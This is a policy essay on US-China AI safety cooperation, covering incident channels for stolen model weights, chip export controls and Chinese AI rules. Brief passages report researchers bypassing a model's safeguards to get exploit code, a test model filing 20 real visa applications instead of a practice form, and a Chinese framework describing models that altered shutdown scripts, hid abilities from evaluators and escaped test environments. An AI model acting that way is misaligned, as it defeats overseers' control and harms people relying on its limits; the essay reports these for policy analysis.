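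Some in Washington object too. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. This is a serious objection to Plan A and the MIRI draft, but it has little force against a crisis hotline.

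### A stolen model, step by step

Suppose a criminal group pays an engineer at an American company to copy the weights of an unreleased model. No channel between governments can help until the company notices the theft. Its security staff might see a large transfer within hours, or they might find out weeks later, when somebody offers the model for sale.

The next step is for the company to tell Washington, but the process may stop there, because no federal law specifically requires it to report the theft. If it does report, officials have to decide whether the theft is serious enough to tell China about. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, is one of the more detailed public designs for such a channel. It lists stolen weights that spread uncontrollably among the reasons for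 having one.

However, their definition of an incident covers only events that endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. A stolen copy sitting unused on a criminal's hard drive might not qualify, although a warning would be most useful at that point. For theft, a better trigger would be the loss of control over the weights of any model above an agreed level of danger, whether or not anyone has used the copy.

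*Incident reporting*, another proposal for the two countries, calls for a written notice within 48 hours of an incident, sent through existing secure contacts. The notice would briefly cover the failure, its impact, whether the developer had contained it, and what would follow. It would also include a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model and its abilities. This format suits a malfunction better than a theft. A developer can switch off a faulty system and report that it has contained the problem, but after a theft it may never know how many copies exist.

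Elmgren and Koh would limit the notice to technical facts and leave out who was responsible. They suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line, as it already does for a similar line on nuclear risks, with help from CAISI, the government's testing centre. The Chinese foreign ministry could receive the notice together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which has more technical knowledge.

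China could then search for the copy on its own networks, block downloads, or warn its banks and power companies. It would not have to do any of this, because Elmgren and Koh's channel is voluntary and carries no enforceable commitments. They think this makes it easier to agree on. But their proposal also has much of the weakness that supporters of obligations see in an exchange of methods, because a government could still decide not to call, even with the procedure in writing.

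The process might also start in China, if Chinese police found the stolen American model on a server in Shenzhen before the company noticed the theft. Bessent said in November that each country would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cited the official text of his speech. It's unclear from that wording whether a country could also use the channel to report that it had found another country's model. It should be able to, because it may be the only one that knows about the theft.

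### Why the victim may keep quiet

A theft notice meant to keep an advanced American model from criminals might help the Chinese government get the model. Once China's security services knew that criminals held a copy, they could try to buy it or break into the thieves' computers, which are probably less well defended than the developer's. Beijing could promise not to go after stolen copies, but Washington would struggle to tell whether it had kept the promise.

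The two countries would not share this risk equally. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so most notices about stolen models would go from Washington to Beijing. The exchange would be fairer if the channel also covered models that act without permission, because China would then have more to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several such cases from this summer, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

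Companies have their own reasons to stay silent, such as the risk of losing customers, but they sometimes report embarrassing events anyway. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. But reporting this gave no rival a chance to obtain the model.

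Washington could make a notice less risky by leaving out the model's name and abilities, or by waiting until police had recovered the known copies. But leaving out those details would make it harder for China to know what to defend against, and waiting might bring the warning too late. Silence is also risky, because if criminals used an American model to attack Chinese power stations, Beijing might conclude that the United States was behind it. Washington would therefore have a strong reason to call once an attack had started, but I would not count on it calling before then.

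### What each government knows about its own companies

In an October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel has a more basic problem, which is that leading AI companies in both countries don't currently provide the information the governments would need to pass on.

No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

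The White House toughened its position in October. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported that, after Anthropic's disclosures, the task force said AI companies must disclose incidents and repair the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that the task force called this a national security obligation but did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement.

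Later events make the "mandate" look weaker. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer notes that the incident-handling practices three federal agencies published the next day were voluntary. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still discussing why it was *considering* mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

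Lee and Hedlin's point therefore mostly stands. The government has told companies to report, and those that want its goodwill may do so, but they have no legal duty to. Michael's role also fits poorly with Elmgren and Koh's advice to keep the channel civilian. If his office receives the reports, information meant for a civilian line to Beijing will go first to a military department.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, does not fill the gap. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promise to identify and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for doing so. A company could discover a theft, fix the weakness and tell nobody in government without breaking the accord.

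Lee and Hedlin also think the federal testing centre has too little money. They put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the British institute also tests American models. Staffing a telephone line costs little, so the budget matters more for assessing a theft. Officials who have never tested the stolen model must take the company's word for how dangerous it is.

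China's government has much more power over its companies. The internet regulator recently required them to test for security, make models traceable and guard against loss of control. Elmgren and Koh note that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Lee and Hedlin count at least four bodies that share supervision, including the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal records. A report of a theft could reach one of these bodies without reaching whoever answers the line.

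Lee and Hedlin want both governments to fix this at home. The US would make testing compulsory, and an industry body or a public agency would choose and pay the auditors so that companies could not pick lenient ones. In China, the internet regulator would define what companies must report, while technical bodies would develop the tests. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is poor but would start work on the channel anyway, because a mature system may take too long to develop. That makes sense for an attack that spreads across several countries, which a government can see for itself, but less sense for a theft, which may be visible only inside the company.

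### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known emergency hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its telegrams by messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) recounts that leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

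The record with China is much worse. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh say that China did not use that line during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, or in 2023 when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart about the balloon.

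In all these cases the two governments were in dispute, and refusing to talk was a way of showing anger. A theft by criminals should be easier to discuss. To keep it that way, Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for incidents that are clearly the work of a state. But on the first day of a theft, nobody may know who the thief is. Washington already accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale, so China would be an obvious suspect. American officials might not want to call, and Chinese officials might take a call as an accusation.

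China might also stay silent about its own incidents. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models. But in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests China might close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, rather than share what had happened.

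*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. Elmgren and Koh's design applies the same idea by keeping the line in use with regular exchanges about ordinary matters. Officials who already know each other should find it easier to call and be less tempted to treat the call itself as a concession.

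Godek and Elmgren find some support for this in the meetings on safety at sea that the two militaries hold under a 1998 agreement. They think such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and benefit both sides. But China cancelled these meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. Regular contact didn't prevent the break, though it may have made the talks easier to restart.

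Moving the line to civilian agencies might help, but China also suspended climate talks over the same visit. Sanctions could do similar damage. When Washington threatened them against Chinese AI companies this summer, Triolo warned that Beijing's retaliation could end the planned AI dialogue, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. If staff on both sides exchanged weekly test messages, each government would at least learn that the other had stopped answering before it needed to report a stolen model.

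## The view that China is itself the danger to guard against

A warning line makes sense if both governments are trying to keep advanced models away from a third party, but some people in Washington think China is the danger. A criminal gang with a stolen model could do serious harm, but the Chinese state has professional hackers, an army and far more computing power to run the model on. Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Shortly before the Beijing summit, he warned in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest national security threat facing the United States and its allies.

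People who hold this view would rely on *denial*, which means keeping American chips and models out of Chinese hands. Its main attraction is that it doesn't need China's consent. Washington can write an export rule alone, tighten it when it finds a gap, and punish companies that break it, without having to check whether Beijing is keeping a promise.

Denial might also make American AI safer. In a policy memo in May, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and spend less time on safety. Both governments might also put off regulation for fear of falling behind, according to the news site Domino Theory. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument is reasonable, because a company that is a year ahead can spend another month on testing without losing its lead.

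### Critics who expect delay and no restraint

Some supporters of denial see little point in talking to Beijing about AI. After the May summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Andy Kim, another Democratic senator, was open to talks if he could see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

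In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found it ironic that Beijing had asked both sides to "honor our words" while it engaged in industrial espionage and American chips were being smuggled into China. The paper barely mentions the AI talks, so it mostly shows a general distrust of Chinese promises. Trump himself has wavered, rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety a week after his September summit with Xi produced an AI dialogue (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

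Suppose the Commerce Department has a new chip rule ready a month before a session of the dialogue, and the officials running the dialogue ask it to wait because the rule might spoil the meeting. If Commerce agrees, Beijing has a reason to keep scheduling meetings and never finish anything. McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI, so even a few short delays could matter.

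The 2024 Geneva meeting gives the critics some support, because the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie still wants talks, but it would reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety promises.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

The critics' best precedent is a promise Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. American newspapers had reported that summer that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from hacking. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and he and Obama announced the result during his state visit.

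According to the White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and there would be a hotline for problems with particular requests.

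In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China. It counted about 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016.

FireEye's count had been falling since the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the decline can't have begun because Xi kept his word, perhaps for fear of the sanctions. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, which showed that the US government could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which was bringing military hacking under central control at the time. An officer who had been stealing secrets on the side for a local company might well have stopped.

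The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it described the remaining groups as more focused and still successful. In the following years, much of the hacking seems to have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, which was generally better at avoiding detection. These explanations are compatible, and the count alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

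American officials later concluded that the theft had continued or resumed. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The US Trade Representative reported the same month that commercial hacking had continued and appeared to be increasing. In December, the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and a senior official said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. China denied the accusations.

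The wording made this kind of dispute likely. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, since both governments do it, and banned theft only when the purpose was commercial. Chinese hackers could copy the plans of a jet engine for the air force without breaking the pledge, but not to help an airliner manufacturer. The break-in could look identical in both cases, and one state-owned company might build both engines. When the security company CrowdStrike reported attacks on American technology and drug companies within days of the pledge, it had to infer the motive from the targets, which it thought had little to offer a traditional spy.

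Model weights would make the problem worse, because a spy agency can use the same files for hacking that a software company could use to build a product. The agreement also gave nobody the power to settle a dispute. The ministers could discuss a case at their meetings, but neither government had agreed to accept anyone else's finding. When Washington declared a breach in 2018 and Beijing denied it, the agreement provided no further way to resolve the matter.

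The pledge may have helped to prolong the fall in theft, and even a temporary fall is useful. But the pledge came with a threat of sanctions, so it is a poor example for anyone who wants promises without pressure, unlike McGuire, who wants both.

### McGuire's case for pressure and talks

McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from non-state actors. He says a biological weapon made with AI's help could be catastrophic for both, and dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he doesn't think China will cooperate in good faith yet, because Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists obtaining models. He also thinks an agreement signed now would be impossible to verify.

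He considers three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope for the best. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to make China negotiate. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls, while holding a narrow dialogue on safety that excludes chips. He thinks the third is the only responsible choice.

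McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms have, so Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. He thinks much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He says the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. On those figures, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable at hacking as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. A Chinese government that far behind might accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones, and it would be more afraid of being caught cheating.

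McGuire gives no calculation for the wider gap, so 24 months is best treated as an informed guess. A bigger problem is that his historical example offers little evidence that a lead gets rivals to negotiate. He points out that nuclear talks with the Soviet Union achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the hotline and a partial test ban followed within nine months. But the United States had a large nuclear lead throughout the 1950s, and it did not produce an agreement. The first treaty limiting long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This record suggests that fear gets rivals to negotiate, and perhaps equality as well.

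Others think the pressure would spoil the talks. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wrote in his newsletter that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical safety discussions harder. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory reports both views. Mallaby thinks the controls have already failed, since China has built powerful AI anyway.

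MacCarthy (2026) makes a related objection in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. He argues that Beijing already sees its reliance on American chips as a weakness that Washington could exploit, and that controls only speed up its efforts to make its own. This may well be true in the long run. But if McGuire's 2% is anywhere near right, replacing American chips will take years, and McGuire is worried about that period.

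### Shutting foreigners out of a model

Washington has tried three kinds of denial this year, and the bluntest was the order that restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, which lets the department tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product without first writing a public rule. The order also applied to *deemed exports*, in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. It therefore covered a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

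Anthropic could not check its users' nationality when they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to look for security holes in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the government acted at least partly because it suspected that groups in China could use American models to attack critical US infrastructure.

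The order lasted less than three weeks in its full form. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a program that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. These details come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

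An order like this can stop a foreign customer who uses his real name. American AI companies already refused Chinese users, but many got in through intermediaries in other countries, and a ban based on nationality can't catch them unless the company checks identities properly. The order also didn't cover other models. Anthropic said that in its tests several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes.

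It was also a strange way to deal with criminals, because it still allowed access to an American planning to attack a hospital in Ohio but denied it to a Canadian nurse. The new classifier probably did more for the aim Bessent announced in May, because it screens everyone's requests the same way.

McGuire supports controls on models in principle, but on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* he called it "insane" that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes allowed the chips used to make such models to go to China.

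### Selling chips under licence

One of the gaps McGuire wants to close is legal. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful AI chips, but not of more advanced designs such as the B30A. An exporter that needs a licence has to tell the government what it wants to sell and to whom. The government can then refuse, limit the quantity, or attach conditions.

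For much of the year the policy made little difference. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not shipping. Nvidia needed the Chinese government's approval as well as Washington's, and Harding says it was still seeking China's in May.

Licensing can keep a large Chinese company from openly buying the best American chips, but it doesn't affect chips made in China, and smugglers bypass it. Washington has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to find out where they go. Licensing also left a gap because a Chinese company could legally use the best chips without buying any.

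### Renting chips abroad

The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains that until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia. Export controls applied when chips crossed a border, and the rented chips stayed in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised companies that selling computing power was a service outside its rules.

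In mid-November, BIS released a rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to companies from about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

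The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a job across connected sites.

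The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Singapore starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs permission. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers must find out who ultimately owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the centre won't disclose this, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule applies even when a customer from another country is training a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

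This should make it much harder for a large Chinese developer to rent enough computing power for its next advanced model. But 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which is fairly normal for training, could still do all the calculations behind DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training one, so a gang with stolen weights could stay well below the limit. The limit would not apply to a gang based in, say, Romania.

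The rule sets detailed limits on who may rent a chip, but it also removes a control on who may receive a model's weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the new rule deletes it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Stealing weights is still a crime, and Commerce can presumably send another letter like the one Anthropic received.

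The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's legal authority. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented computing, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but as of mid-November the Senate had not.

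The rule pleased those in Congress who see China as the main danger. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to Beijing, wants Congress to go further and ban all sales of advanced chips to China.

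### What denial leaves open

Even if all these controls worked perfectly, criminals could still attack both countries using an American model through an ordinary account or a Chinese model they had downloaded. Supporters of denial can reply that with fewer chips, China will take longer to build a dangerous model, so criminals will have to wait longer to download it. That delay is useful, but by McGuire's own estimate it lasts two years at most. After that, the safety of the Chinese model depends on decisions made in China, and American export rules don't affect who may download it.

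The other reply is that Washington can have both the controls and the talks, and the November rule is good evidence for this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore wrote a major new restriction on China while he was leading the AI dialogue with Beijing. The rule came out days before the Shenzhen summit, and the two presidents still met.

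That is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage. The scandal also involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips and that denies diverting any to China. Congress was demanding action, and Business Standard reported that the scandal had emboldened supporters of stricter controls. Without this pressure, the rule might have taken much longer.

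Critics' best evidence that the talks had weakened the controls would be a document or testimony showing that officials held back a finished rule to protect a session of the dialogue. A pattern would also count, such as Commerce repeatedly postponing controls just before AI sessions and issuing them at other times, or approving chips it had previously refused without giving a new technical reason. A late rule or a generous licence would not be enough, because Washington could soften a control for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, and the two countries are also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. The approval of the H200 doesn't count as evidence, because it came four months before the two governments agreed to hold the talks.

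If data centres are still serving large Chinese customers without licences after the February deadline and Commerce does nothing, the critics will have reason to ask what Bessent's team said about the rule in its meetings with He Lifeng.

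## What Beijing wants from the talks

Beijing says it wants to cooperate on AI safety, and it also wants Washington to stop using safety as a reason to hold China back. Washington presents its export controls as protection against a dangerous rival, while China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists such controls among the safety risks of AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) puts cutting off other countries' chips, software and services in the same short group of risks as the theft of model weights. The framework doesn't name the United States, but it clearly refers to US policy.

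### The official position

Xi set out both aims on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for AI to be "secure and controllable". He said governments should use laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He also asked them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". In September, TC260 repeated his words on monitoring and human control almost exactly, so the speech seems to guide domestic policy as well as diplomacy.

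Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen in November. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had just opposed the new American rule on remote access to chips.

The best evidence for the complaint about American motives is a September essay by Dario Amodei of the American company Anthropic. He proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models and letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, but he also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of weights, partly to preserve the American lead. China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well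 as on safety.

That seems reasonable, since China can't be expected to welcome a safety plan that depends on its own companies falling behind. TC260 also has a point about supplies, because a hospital that suddenly loses software updates may be left with unpatched security holes. But the complaint is much weaker against Amodei's proposal to secure American model weights. Securing them doesn't stop a Chinese company from training its own model, so Beijing could support the proposal without giving up anything it is entitled to.

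### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

China's other main objection is to a few countries or companies making the rules for everyone. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 15 September that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). He wants the United Nations to play the main role. One practical argument for this is that a gang with a stolen model could run it in a country that had never signed a US-China agreement.

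China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in June that preparations were speeding up and that all parties were welcome to join. A month later, Xi announced that the organisation had been established in Shanghai. TC260 names it as a place to align rules and technical standards.

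In the same speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese weather warning system. He also promised to set up AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union. These offers may win support for China, but they don't keep advanced models from criminals. Vaid (2026) described the speech as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance, in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*.

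Beijing's objection to exclusive groups is difficult to reconcile with holding talks with only the United States. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue brought China closer to the American approach, and whether it was enough to govern AI worldwide, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He didn't answer either question directly. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he repeated his support for the UN and said China would also keep talking to Washington.

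The tension became more obvious in October, when Wang said the two countries should do more than guard against risks and should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If two governments draft rules for everyone else, they are close to being the closed club that Beijing dislikes. China could reduce the problem by taking any draft to the UN, but Washington has been cautious about a UN-centred approach and even about the words "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

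### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars don't speak for their government, and several have made more specific proposals than it has. In May, Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, collected some of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic. She would start with exchanges on testing models, a shared vocabulary for risks, and ways for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. She also suggests scenario exercises, in which officials practise responding to an invented crisis, either together or separately. One of her reasons is that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

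Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the governments to name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and have officials meet technical experts regularly. Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, wants a crisis line with clear conditions for using it. Both spoke to China Daily during Xi's visit to Washington. Their suggestions overlap heavily with American proposals for the incident channel.

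Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is open to exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. This conflicts with Bessent's May plan to spread American practices abroad. Cai also insists that poorer countries must have a say. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded Chinese think tank, is closer to the American habit of focusing on the two powers. It argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead others towards an effective system.

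The boldest proposals appeared in March, after Tsinghua scholars met Brookings researchers in Munich. In Tsinghua University's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, Xiao recommends restricting the release of any model that testers have shown can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers could give access in stages and withhold the weights until safety research catches up. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University wants a binding convention with minimum standards for reviewing open models. It would be based partly on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

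Sun departs furthest from the official line. He proposes bringing highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls, and requiring cloud companies to check who is renting computers to train large models. He thinks the current American controls mostly serve competition but concedes that they also help keep capable models from unidentified users. TC260, by contrast, complained about export controls six months later. The controls Sun proposes would still be very different from the American ones, because several countries would write them and they wouldn't single out China.

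Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues, proposes using the US-China channel for crises, military risks and misuse, and leaving wider rules and the sharing of benefits to international bodies. This division could avoid the argument about clubs. Yao and colleagues also expected the involvement of trade officials to bring export controls into the talks, which American supporters of a narrow dialogue want to prevent.

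### The rules Chinese developers already face

China's main binding rules on these models are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023 and cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Zhao explains that a provider may have to pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch. It must then police content, protect users and label AI output. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. By 2025, providers had registered more than 300 models, according to People's Daily Online's *完善大语言模型治理体系 守护数智时代网络安全* (2025).

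The measures address criminals who use a company's own service. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must act, for example by warning the user or closing the account. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. But the measures don't specifically require providers to protect weights, and they don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. Zhao adds that publishing weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service, which is a large gap in a country where most leading models are open-weight.

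Other Chinese laws partly fill these gaps. Companies have general duties to secure their networks, and rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. A theft of weights might qualify, but Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the public might not hear about it. He gives the related example of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that took down its public list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish new findings through state databases.

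TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The opening pages show that Chinese officials recognize risks that worry American researchers. TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast or in what direction it does so. It describes models that altered a shutdown script to avoid being shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

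The committee also warns that AI lets an attacker carry out a complex cyberattack by giving instructions in ordinary language. It notes that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It traces the theft of model weights partly to flaws in chips and in the platforms that manage computing power.

The framework is guidance, so it can't oblige a company to lock up its weights or stop a criminal from using its model. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. His interviewer says it also sets red lines for people who download and use open models. A company may follow the framework closely to stay on good terms with the regulator, but a foreign gang that has already downloaded the model doesn't have that incentive.

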